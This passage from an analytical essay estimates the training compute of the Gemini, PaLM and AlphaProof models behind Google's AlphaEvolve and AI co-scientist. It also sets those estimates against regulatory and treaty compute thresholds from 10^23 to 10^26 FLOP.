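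The loop adds only inference compute, and little of it compared with Gemini's training. In one of the larger examples in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, the payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. Suppose that each one took 50,000 tokens and that the model used 100 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, writing the programs would take

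2 × 100 × 10^9 × 6,000 × 50,000 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP,

less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^25.

Testing the programs can take far more compute. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per program feasible. At that rate, testing 6,000 programs on TPU v4 chips at 40% utilization would take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A cap on training would not cover this compute unless each test consisted of training a model, in which case each model would count separately.

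### How much the larger model contributes

In AlphaEvolve, Flash responds faster than Pro, so it can produce many candidates. Pro occasionally makes better suggestions, which can keep the search from stalling. If a cap had allowed Flash but not Pro, Google could still have built AlphaEvolve with Flash alone, but it's unclear how well that version would have worked.

Novikov and colleagues compared the full AlphaEvolve with a version that used only a single small model, having both look for faster ways to multiply matrices. They ran each version three times from different random starts and averaged the scores over several matrix sizes. The full system did better, and they call the improvement significant, but they show it only as a curve and don't name the small model. They tested other parts of AlphaEvolve on a second problem, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one, but did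 not repeat the small-model test on it.

The result is also hard to interpret because Novikov and colleagues mix small and large models partly to get more varied suggestions, so removing the large model removed some of that variety too. An averaged curve doesn't show which records the small model would have missed. They write that AlphaEvolve "performs increasingly better as the underlying LLM improves", which is plausible, but comparing one mixture with one small model can't establish a trend.

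FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, did not benefit from larger models at all. The two systems differ in several ways:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | one function of 10–20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerator chips |
| Model samples needed | millions | thousands |
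| Information in the prompt | earlier solutions only | also instructions, papers and test results |
| Effect of larger models | none | better results |

AlphaEvolve's larger prompts and programs probably explain the last row, because they let a stronger model use its knowledge of mathematics and plan changes across several parts of a program. FunSearch's models saw only a few short functions, where these abilities were of little use, and they were also trained only on code.

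The number of samples matters most when testing is slow. If a test takes a second, a developer restricted to small models could partly compensate for the models' weakness by making more attempts. But if each test takes 100 compute-hours, a million attempts would need 100 million compute-hours, while 5,000 would need half a million. A cap on training compute would therefore have hurt AlphaEvolve most on engineering problems that are slow to test and least on mathematical problems that are quick to test.

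Later work suggests that Google's particular models are not essential. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, though it had AlphaEvolve's published scores as a target. The system also achieved good results for its cost with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. However, open-weight models can be large. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

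In the test of AlphaProof Nexus, by contrast, the smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine Erdős problems. But those problems required complete proofs, so a small model could get no credit for an almost correct one. In AlphaEvolve, a small model can get credit for a slightly better program, so using only Flash probably worsened the results, but less drastically.

### Why Epoch AI puts Gemini 2.0 Pro above 10^25

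Epoch AI includes Gemini 2.0 Pro in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP but labels the entry "Speculative" and gives no number. Epoch did not use benchmark imputation because Gemini 2.0 Pro came out later than the other models in the comparison, so algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high.

Epoch AI included the model anyway because Gemini 2.0 Pro did at least as well on benchmarks as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and because Google DeepMind had enough hardware for training on this scale.

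The first reason is weak. The true figure for 1.5 Pro could be below 10^25. Even if the estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 is right, a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency would have let Google match 1.5 Pro's scores with 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI rejected imputation for the newer model because of this same kind of progress.

The hardware argument is better, although Google may not have used all its chips on one model. By the end of 2023, Google had trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra with an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it had newer, faster chips for Gemini 2.0. It had little reason to train its new leading model with less than a fifth of Ultra's compute, unless efficiency had improved enormously.

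If Google followed Epoch AI's trend for large models, in which training compute grows four to five times a year, Gemini 2.0 Pro took roughly 6 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. This extrapolates from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out about a year earlier, and assumes that the figure of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for that model is right.

### The estimate from TPU v6e clusters

The forum analyst who put Ultra at 8 × 10^25 FLOP has a much higher estimate for Gemini 2.0, 6–9 × 10^26. It assumes two or three clusters of 100,000 TPU v6e chips, each contributing 3 × 10^26. The v6e, which Google also calls Trillium, has a peak speed of 9.18 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, one cluster performs

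100,000 × 9.18 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10^6 = 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP per month.

Three months on one cluster gives 2.9 × 10^26, which matches the analyst's figure. Two clusters would give about 6 × 10^26 and three about 9 × 10^26.

Data Center Dynamics (DCD) reported in *Google makes 6th generation TPUs generally available* that Google used Trillium chips to train Gemini 2.0. When the chip became generally available, Google Cloud wrote that it had deployed more than 100,000 of them on a single network and could extend one training job to hundreds of thousands. These figures describe the network's capacity, so they don't show how many chips trained Gemini 2.0 or for how long.

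The weakest assumption is that Google used two or three whole clusters to train Gemini 2.0 Pro. The analyst acknowledged the compute might have gone into a larger, unannounced Gemini 2.0 Ultra instead. Google also needed chips for Flash, experiments and running its existing products.

The timing makes the estimate even less likely. Google announced the v6e in May 2024. The training data for Gemini 2.0 runs to June 2024, and the first Gemini 2.0 models were out by December. For a three-month run to finish in time, Google would have needed 200,000 to 300,000 of these chips running by about September. Gemini 2.0 Pro followed in early 2025, which allows slightly more time. If the estimate were right, Pro would have taken more compute than xAI's Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

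A much smaller run on the same chips would still have passed 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, a full cluster reaches that total in a little over three days, and a tenth of a cluster reaches it in about a month.

### The estimate from TPU v5p pods

Google's own technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes training on a different chip, the TPU v5p, using several pods of 8,960 chips each in multiple data centers. It calls "this model family" the first that Google trained on the v5p.

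It is unclear whether that family includes Gemini 2.0. The report introduces 2.0 and 2.5 together as the Gemini 2.X family and compares the training software with that of Gemini 1.5, which suggests the description covers both generations. But most of the surrounding text is about Gemini 2.5 alone. If "this model family" means only 2.5, the report is consistent with DCD's account of Gemini 2.0. If it also includes 2.0, Google may have used v5p chips for some 2.0 models or training stages and v6e chips for others.

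The v5p has a peak speed of 4.59 × 10^14 FLOP/s. By the hardware method, one pod at 40% utilization performs

8,960 × 4.59 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10^6 = 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP per month.

Reaching 10^25 FLOP therefore takes 2.3 pod-months (one pod-month is one pod running for a month), and reaching 10^26 takes about 23. Google didn't publish the number of pods or the length of the run, so the total could be almost anything in this table:

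| Pods | Chips | 1 month (FLOP) | 3 months (FLOP) | 6 months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,920 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 35,840 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 8 | 71,680 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 16 | 143,360 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 |

"Multiple" pods means at least two, and two pods would pass 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks. If Google used 57,000 chips, the lower count for Ultra, three months of training would amount to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The forum analyst's lowest figure, 6 × 10^26 FLOP, would take 141 pod-months, so Google would have needed 35 pods, or about 315,000 chips, to finish in four months.

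The report also contains an indirect clue about the machine's size. When chips fail, the system drops the affected "slice", a group of chips within one pod, and continues at about 97% of normal speed until the slice recovers. If each slice contributes about 3% of the speed, there were around 33 slices. Google does not give their size. With 1,024 chips per slice, the machine would have had about 34,000 chips, and four months of training would have used 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If each slice was an entire pod, the total would have been 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the forum estimate. The clue therefore mainly sets an upper limit on training compute of roughly 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP per month.

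Lost time has little effect on these figures. The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run, and about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or steps that Google later discarded. So about 89% of the elapsed time advanced the training.

A reasonable guess for Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute is about 10^26 FLOP, with a range from perhaps 2 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26. The lower half of this range seems more likely, because the growth trend and a v5p run with about as many chips as Ultra's both give slightly less than 10^26, while a higher total would require Google to have used a very large number of new chips for one model. The evidence that the total exceeds 10^25 is much stronger than the evidence that it is above or below 10^26.

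### Gemini 2.0 Flash

Gemini 2.0 Flash appears to have no numerical estimate of its training compute. It isn't on Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also counts 22 models that it believes took less than 10^25 FLOP, though it can't confidently rule out that they took more, and Flash may be one of them. Epoch AI considers OpenAI's comparable "mini" models likely to be below 10^25 FLOP because they are small.

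The 6ND rule gives a sense of what Flash would have needed to exceed that level. With as much text as Llama 3.1, about 15.6 trillion tokens, Flash would need

10^25 ÷ (6 × 15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 107 billion

active parameters. With twice as much text it would need about 53 billion. Both numbers seem high for a model that Google designed to be fast and cheap to run. A model with 10 billion active parameters and Llama's amount of text would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Flash therefore probably took somewhere between 10^24 and 10^25, although this is little more than an informed guess.

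Google presumably used distillation to train 2.0 Flash, since it did so for the Flash-sized models in both the 1.5 and the 2.5 series, according to *Gemini 2.5*. In distillation, a larger model, called the teacher, also has to process the training text, though only in a forward pass. If the teacher had five times as many active parameters as 2.0 Flash, it would use 10 operations for every 6 used to train the smaller model, so including them would raise the total by a factor of 2.7.

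A law that counted the teacher's predictions could push Flash over 10^25 even if Flash's own training was well below that. Stored predictions would probably not count under Erben and colleagues' exclusion for reusable training material. Even if Flash's own training was below a strict cap, Flash may have depended on a teacher whose training was above it. Google could not have trained that teacher under the cap, so Flash would have had to learn from a weaker model or directly from the text.

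### Gemini 2.5 and the models AlphaEvolve uses now

Epoch AI also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as above 10^25 FLOP without giving a specific estimate. Its reasons are nearly the same as for 2.0 Pro, but 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, which further complicates imputation.

The v5p calculation applies more clearly to Gemini 2.5 than to 2.0, since the report *Gemini 2.5* describes those pods. Even if the number of pods were known, the calculation would cover only the initial training. Google says it increased the compute for reinforcement learning but doesn't give the amount. Another forum comment suggests that Google might have used two to four clusters of 100,000 v6e chips for initial training in 2025. At 40% utilization, three months on those clusters would give 6 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. This estimate relies on speculation about Google's capacity, though, and the report names the v5p instead.

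Google has since changed the models behind AlphaEvolve several times. When it first offered the system to selected cloud customers, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, still described the combination as Flash for speed and Pro for depth. Customers can now choose one or two models for each experiment and set how often AlphaEvolve calls each. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists the model that runs if they don't choose:

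| Date of the experiment | Default model |
|---|---|
| Before June 30, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| June 30 to September 28, 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| September 29 to October 25, 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| From October 26, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon |

Customers can also select Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Gemini 3.7 Flash and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its tutorial, Google uses 3.5 Flash for 70% of the calls and 3.1 Pro for 30%. It recommends using the stronger model for a larger share of calls if customers want better programs in fewer rounds, at a higher cost.

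Until late October 2026, then, Google considered a Flash model on its own good enough to be the default. This is further evidence that AlphaEvolve can work without the largest models, at least on ordinary commercial problems. For example, the retailer Coolblue needed only 200 rounds to reduce the error of its sales forecasts by more than 5%, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, though they don't mention which model it used. But a Flash model from 2026 may have been trained with more compute than Gemini 2.0 Pro. The name "Flash" indicates a model's place within its own generation, and generations differ too much to infer training compute from it.

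The models after Gemini 2.5 have no compute estimates comparable with those for Ultra or 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI, extrapolating from past growth, predicts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and Google's largest models would be obvious candidates. However, Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason not to assume that any particular one of Google's largest models exceeded that level.

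## AI co-scientist

Google announced AI co-scientist on February 19, 2025. It is meant for research questions that, unlike AlphaEvolve's, have no automatic test, so Gemini both writes and judges the ideas. Google appears to have trained no language model specially for the system, so the only relevant figure is Gemini 2.0's training compute. Google hasn't said whether it used Flash or Pro, and a training compute cap of 10^25 FLOP would probably permit Flash but not Pro.

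### How the agents work

The main account is by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and a Supervisor program divides the work among six agents. Each agent is Gemini with its own instructions and, where useful, tools such as web search. Four of them form the main loop:

1. The Generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate among experts.
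2. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. It drops the obviously flawed ones, compares the rest with published work, and breaks them into assumptions that it checks one by one.
3. The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs. Top-ranked ones get a debate of several turns, the others a single comparison.
4. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or departing from the best ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can't displace a good idea.

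The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, and the Meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms. Suppose 90% of the reviews of a proposed drug for ALS, a nerve disease, mention that it may not reach the brain. The Meta-review agent adds this point to the instructions for later reviews, so that all of them cover it.

The system's judgment depends partly on web search. Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent ideas from recently published papers, which it should have rated as not new. Its average novelty score for these ideas was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with search.

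Gottweis and colleagues also had some of the hypotheses tested in laboratories. For acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, oncologists picked five existing drugs from the system's top 30, and three of them inhibited leukemia cells. The system then looked for drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved the viability of one leukemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for non-leukemic control cells. The system's proposal had focused on an effect in a different cell line, MOLM-13, but halving viability there took 1,750 nanomolar, almost ten times the concentration needed in the control cells.

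AI co-scientist proposed three drug targets for liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at two of them worked in lab-grown liver tissue. The system was also asked how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria. In two days, it produced a top hypothesis that matched a finding researchers at Imperial College London had not yet published.

### Flash or Pro

The launch post, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025), describes the system as "built with Gemini 2.0", and Google's *We're launching a new AI system for scientists* (2025) describes it as "built on Gemini 2.0". The paper is hardly more specific. Gottweis and colleagues used "Gemini 2.0 models" for all agents and, in a passage on safety, call these models public. The plural could mean a mixture of Flash and Pro, or it could refer loosely to the family.

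By the rough estimates for AlphaEvolve's models, Flash took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and Pro about 10^26. A single agent that used Pro would be enough to put the system in the right-hand column:

| Cap (FLOP) | All agents used Flash | At least one agent used Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | above the cap | above the cap |
| 10^24 | probably above | above the cap |
| 10^25 | probably below | very probably above |
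| 10^26 | almost certainly below | could be either |

The first row is reliable even though nobody has a good estimate of Flash's training compute. A model trained on as much text as Llama 3.1 would stay under 10^23 FLOP only if it had about 1.1 billion active parameters or fewer. Even the smaller of the two Gemini Nano models had 1.8 billion.

Some hints suggest that AI co-scientist used Flash rather than Pro. Where Gottweis and colleagues name the model used in a test of the system's components, it is 2.0 Flash or 2.5 Flash. They name Pro only as a competitor and as a judge of other models' answers. Pro also came out only in early 2025, and the largest experiment covers research goals that users had entered by February 3 of that year. Flash is also cheaper, which is an obvious reason to use it in a system that calls its model many times.

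None of this is conclusive. Google's researchers could have used Pro before its release, and they may have named Flash in the component tests because the main runs used a different model. Flash seems the better guess for most of the calls, but a few calls to Pro would reverse the answer to the 10^25 question, so I wouldn't call it settled.

### No training of its own

The system improves during a run, but only through text. The Meta-review agent's feedback goes into the other agents' prompts for the next round, and Gottweis and colleagues state that this involves no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They mention reinforcement learning from human and experimental feedback as a possible later addition, which would produce a new model with some training compute of its own.

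Two smaller components could have involved training. The system can call AlphaFold, an existing, separate Google DeepMind model that predicts protein structures. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that Google also built custom safety classifiers for the 2026 release to flag unethical research goals, but doesn't explain how. Even if Google trained them from scratch, such a classifier would normally take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train Gemini.

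### Does more computation improve the hypotheses?

Gottweis and colleagues measured quality with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, gains points when it wins a comparison and loses them when it doesn't. In the standard formula, the chance that A beats B is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of the time.

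The test covered 203 research goals, most of them biomedical. Gottweis and colleagues divided the generation time of each run into ten equal periods. For each period they recorded the highest rating and the average of the ten highest, then averaged both over all the goals. Both measures kept rising, and on 15 difficult goals they saw no sign of a plateau.

This result is weaker than it may sound. The horizontal axis shows the share of a run that has elapsed, not the computation used, so the curves can't show how much a given number of FLOP improves quality. The judge is also Gemini, and later hypotheses come from agents that have read a summary of what won earlier debates. Those hypotheses could score better by matching what the judge tends to favor, without being better science.

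Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and picking the top-rated answer to each question gave 78.4% accuracy. This is good evidence that the ratings track correctness on exam questions, but weaker evidence that they do so on open research problems, where nobody knows the answer yet. The benefit of revision on GPQA was uncertain. The Evolution agent's best answers were right 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best unrevised ones, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2 to 11 percentage points.

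On the 15 difficult goals, the system's hypotheses eventually got clearly higher Elo ratings than answers from Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI's o1 and several other models. OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1 were competitive while using far less computation. Human experts saw a smaller difference. For 11 of the goals, the experts who had set them ranked answers from four systems without knowing which was which. AI co-scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, which is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking and is based on only 11 goals.

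The uncertainty over whether the agents ran on Flash or Pro also affects how to interpret the Elo comparison. If they ran on Flash, the comparison suggests that extra computation at run time let a smaller model outperform a larger one, which would make a cap on training compute less of an obstacle. If they ran on Pro, it shows only that Pro does better with many attempts and reviews than with a single attempt.

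### How much computation a run takes

Google has not published how much computation AI co-scientist uses. Gottweis and colleagues cite the "immense computational resources" needed as one reason for not releasing the code. Their pseudocode stops a run when it reaches a maximum number of ideas or of matches per idea, but they don't give a value for either. According to Google DeepMind, most of the computation goes into verifying hypotheses rather than generating them.

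A cap on training compute would not cover the compute used by an AI co-scientist run, however large, because the run, unlike AlphaProof's test-time reinforcement learning, does not change the model's parameters.

A single run is also very unlikely to approach the compute of a large training run. If the model used 100 billion parameters per token, at two operations each, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take

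10^25 ÷ (2 × 100 × 10^9) = 5 × 10^13 tokens,

or 50 trillion. To get through that many in the two days that the bacterial question took, the system would have had to process about 290 million tokens a second. Thousands of users could add up to a great deal of computation, of course, but it would still be inference.

### Later versions

Google first released the paper as the preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist*, a title that Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* still lists. A revised version appeared in *Nature* on May 19, 2026, according to Nature Asia. The revised paper says the study used Gemini 2.0 and mentions Gemini 3 only as a model that should improve the results.

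On the same day, Google DeepMind announced Hypothesis Generation, a tool for individual researchers, and said that organizations including Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories had been previewing an enterprise version. The announcement identifies the model only as Gemini, as does Google Cloud's documentation for business customers, *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*. Customers can see how long each run took and how many tokens it read and wrote, but they would also need the number of active parameters to convert the token counts into FLOP. A 2026 release probably uses a model newer than Gemini 2.0, but neither page confirms this.

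Gottweis and colleagues designed the system so that its model could be replaced, and they suggest that it could run on OpenAI's GPT 5.4 or Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as well as on Gemini 3. Changing the model can affect how well the parts work. In 2,000 comparisons between randomly chosen ideas, the debate format was more accurate than a simple prompt when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not when both used 2.0 Flash.

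AI co-scientist therefore has no single training-compute figure, and each estimate applies only to a particular model and date. The leukemia and liver results were produced with Gemini 2.0, so the compute behind the model customers use today doesn't affect whether a cap would have prevented them. As with AlphaEvolve, Google could have run the same design on Flash alone. It is unknown how much worse the hypotheses would have been than with Pro, because the component tests compare two generations of Flash, not Flash with Pro.

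## Where the estimates fall against caps from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP

Most of the official limits between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP are thresholds for reporting or documentation, and developers may train above them. The clearest exception is a draft treaty that would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. That ban would have ruled out PaLM and therefore Med-PaLM. A ban above 10^25 FLOP would have allowed PaLM but very probably not Gemini 1.0 Ultra or Gemini 2.0 Pro. None of the models is clearly above 10^26 FLOP.

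### Who set each level

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, published the draft treaty in November 2025. It would require governments to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international agency. A second limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training of an existing model. Without this second limit, developers could respond to the ban by training their existing large models further.

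An earlier proposal for a ban came from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, which published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter gave no FLOP figure, but Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The proposal therefore amounted to a temporary cap of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at least for models no more efficient than GPT-4.

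The European Union has two compute thresholds. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative, so a narrow model above that level can still fall outside the category. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer then has heavier duties, but can contest the presumption.

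In the United States the usual threshold is 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above that level to the federal government. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, but none of Google's four systems was trained that way. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from Biden's last weeks in office, also used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

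California first tried to regulate large models with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Its definition of a frontier model, which Counsel Stack reproduces, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost condition.

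The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and also covered some smaller models that learned from larger ones, according to FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that an amendment brought the law's coverage into line with California's. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and a comparable one in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

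Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that compute thresholds should pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then help decide what precautions to take. A cap skips the tests, so an error in counting compute could be enough to stop a harmless model.

The levels also differ greatly in how many models they affect. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 in its low scenario and about 80 in its high scenario.

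### The estimates side by side

In the table, a verdict is "undecided" when the cap lies between the low and high estimates. All figures are in FLOP.

| Model | Used in | Low | Central | High | Evidence | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | Med-PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Google's published figures | above | above | below | below |
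| PaLM 2-L | probably Med-PaLM 2 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | press leak | above | above | undecided | below |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Med-Gemini | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | reported chip counts, assumed duration, test scores | above | above | above | undecided |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Med-Gemini, probably AlphaProof's problems | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | test scores | above | above | undecided | below |
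| Gemini 2.0 Pro | AlphaEvolve, perhaps AI co-scientist | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | Google's hardware and past growth | above | above | above | undecided |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | AlphaEvolve, probably AI co-scientist | 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | guess from likely size | above | undecided | undecided | below |
| AlphaProof's prover | AlphaProof | 2.7 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 | published settings, reported chip time | above | undecided | below | below |

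Some of these ranges are more certain than others. PaLM's range covers the possible meanings of "training compute", from the operation count at the low end to all the recorded chip time at the high end. Flash's range is an informed guess, and its central value is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's formal error ranges are often wider. For PaLM 2, a tenfold error in either direction would give a range from 7.3 × 10^23 to 7.3 × 10^25. Google's statement that PaLM 2-L took more compute than PaLM rules out anything below 2.5 × 10^24, and the rest of the range wouldn't change any of the verdicts. For Ultra, an error of a factor of 31 would leave it unclear whether the model exceeded even the 10^25 cap, but the reported chip counts make a total below 10^25 very unlikely.

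Seven of the 28 verdicts are undecided, but in most of those one answer is more likely. PaLM 2 is probably below 10^25 and Ultra below 10^26. Flash is probably between 10^24 and 10^25, and AlphaProof's prover is probably below 10^24. Gemini 2.0 Pro is as likely to be above 10^26 as below it.

The open letter's implied cap of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been slightly more permissive than a cap of 10^25. It would have allowed PaLM and PaLM 2, and the central estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is also below it. Gemini Ultra would probably still have exceeded it.

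### A worked probability for Gemini 1.5 Pro

The central estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above 10^25 by a factor of 1.6. The estimate comes from benchmark imputation, which was wrong by an average factor of 2.2 when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. That average error can be used to estimate roughly how likely it is that the model passed 10^25.

Suppose that the errors are log-normal, so that an estimate is as likely to be twice the truth as half of it, and that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve centered on zero. The natural logarithm of 2.2 is 0.79. In a bell curve the average distance from the center is 0.80 standard deviations, so

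σ = 0.79 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.99.

The true figure is above 10^25 unless the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.6 or more. The natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47, which gives

P = Φ(0.47 ÷ 0.99) = Φ(0.48) ≈ 0.68,

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the given number of standard deviations. The chance is therefore about two in three. Treating the factor of 2.2 as one full standard deviation would give 72%. By the first calculation, the chance is over 99% that the model passed 10^24 and about 3% that it passed 10^26.

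Besides the shape of the curve, the result depends on the errors for Gemini 1.5 Pro being like those for the models in Epoch AI's test, which came from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It also assumes that nothing else is known about the model's compute, but Google has said that the model used "less compute" than Ultra. If that refers to training, very high values are less likely.

The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are centered on zero. Five of Epoch AI's seven test estimates were too high, and the seven averaged 1.4 times the true values (geometric mean). Correcting for that lowers the estimate to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the probability that the model passed 10^25 to about 54%. But the tendency could be chance, since there are only seven cases and two of them are for the same Llama model. The model more likely than not passed 10^25, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger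 claim.

### What Anthropic's statement means for Google's models

Evidence from Anthropic also suggests that outside estimates tend to be too high. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in a post on December 4, 2026 that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high, and that most of the models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish made the same two points. Some of these models advanced the frontier, which Kaplan attributes to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

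One outsider's revision gives some idea of how far off a single estimate was, which a ceiling for most of the models can't show. In the forum thread started by backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov says he had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the statement, Nesov halved the assumed amount of hardware and assumed that the chips had used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which halves their speed. Together these changes cut the estimate to a quarter, about 7.5 × 10^25. Nesov also points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above 10^26.

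How far this applies to Google depends on the evidence behind each estimate. It doesn't apply to PaLM, because Google published the inputs, and it barely applies to PaLM 2, where the doubt is about how to interpret a leaked token count.

Kaplan's point applies most directly to Gemini 1.5 Pro, because benchmark imputation tends to overestimate efficient models. If the method typically overestimated such models by a factor of 1.6, the chance that Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 10^25 FLOP would fall to 50%. Still, Anthropic's remarks about cost somewhat support the method. Epoch AI used test scores to estimate 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic said that the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The models are different, but the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls within the range for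 Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the statement is mainly a reason not to assume that a company trains its best model on all the hardware it can get. The highest estimate, 6 × 10^26 FLOP or more, depends on that assumption. Ultra's estimate depends on it less because outsiders could use reported chip counts, but they still had to guess how many of the chips Google used and for how long.

The claim may apply only partly to Google's models. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, outsiders' estimates for those competitors should be off by less. Google also builds its own chips and may have had less need to economize. Kaplan's statement concerns models from 2026, two or more years after Google trained Ultra and 1.5 Pro. A modest adjustment seems right, with about even odds for Gemini 1.5 Pro at a cap of 10^25 FLOP and less weight on the top of the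 range for 2.0 Pro.

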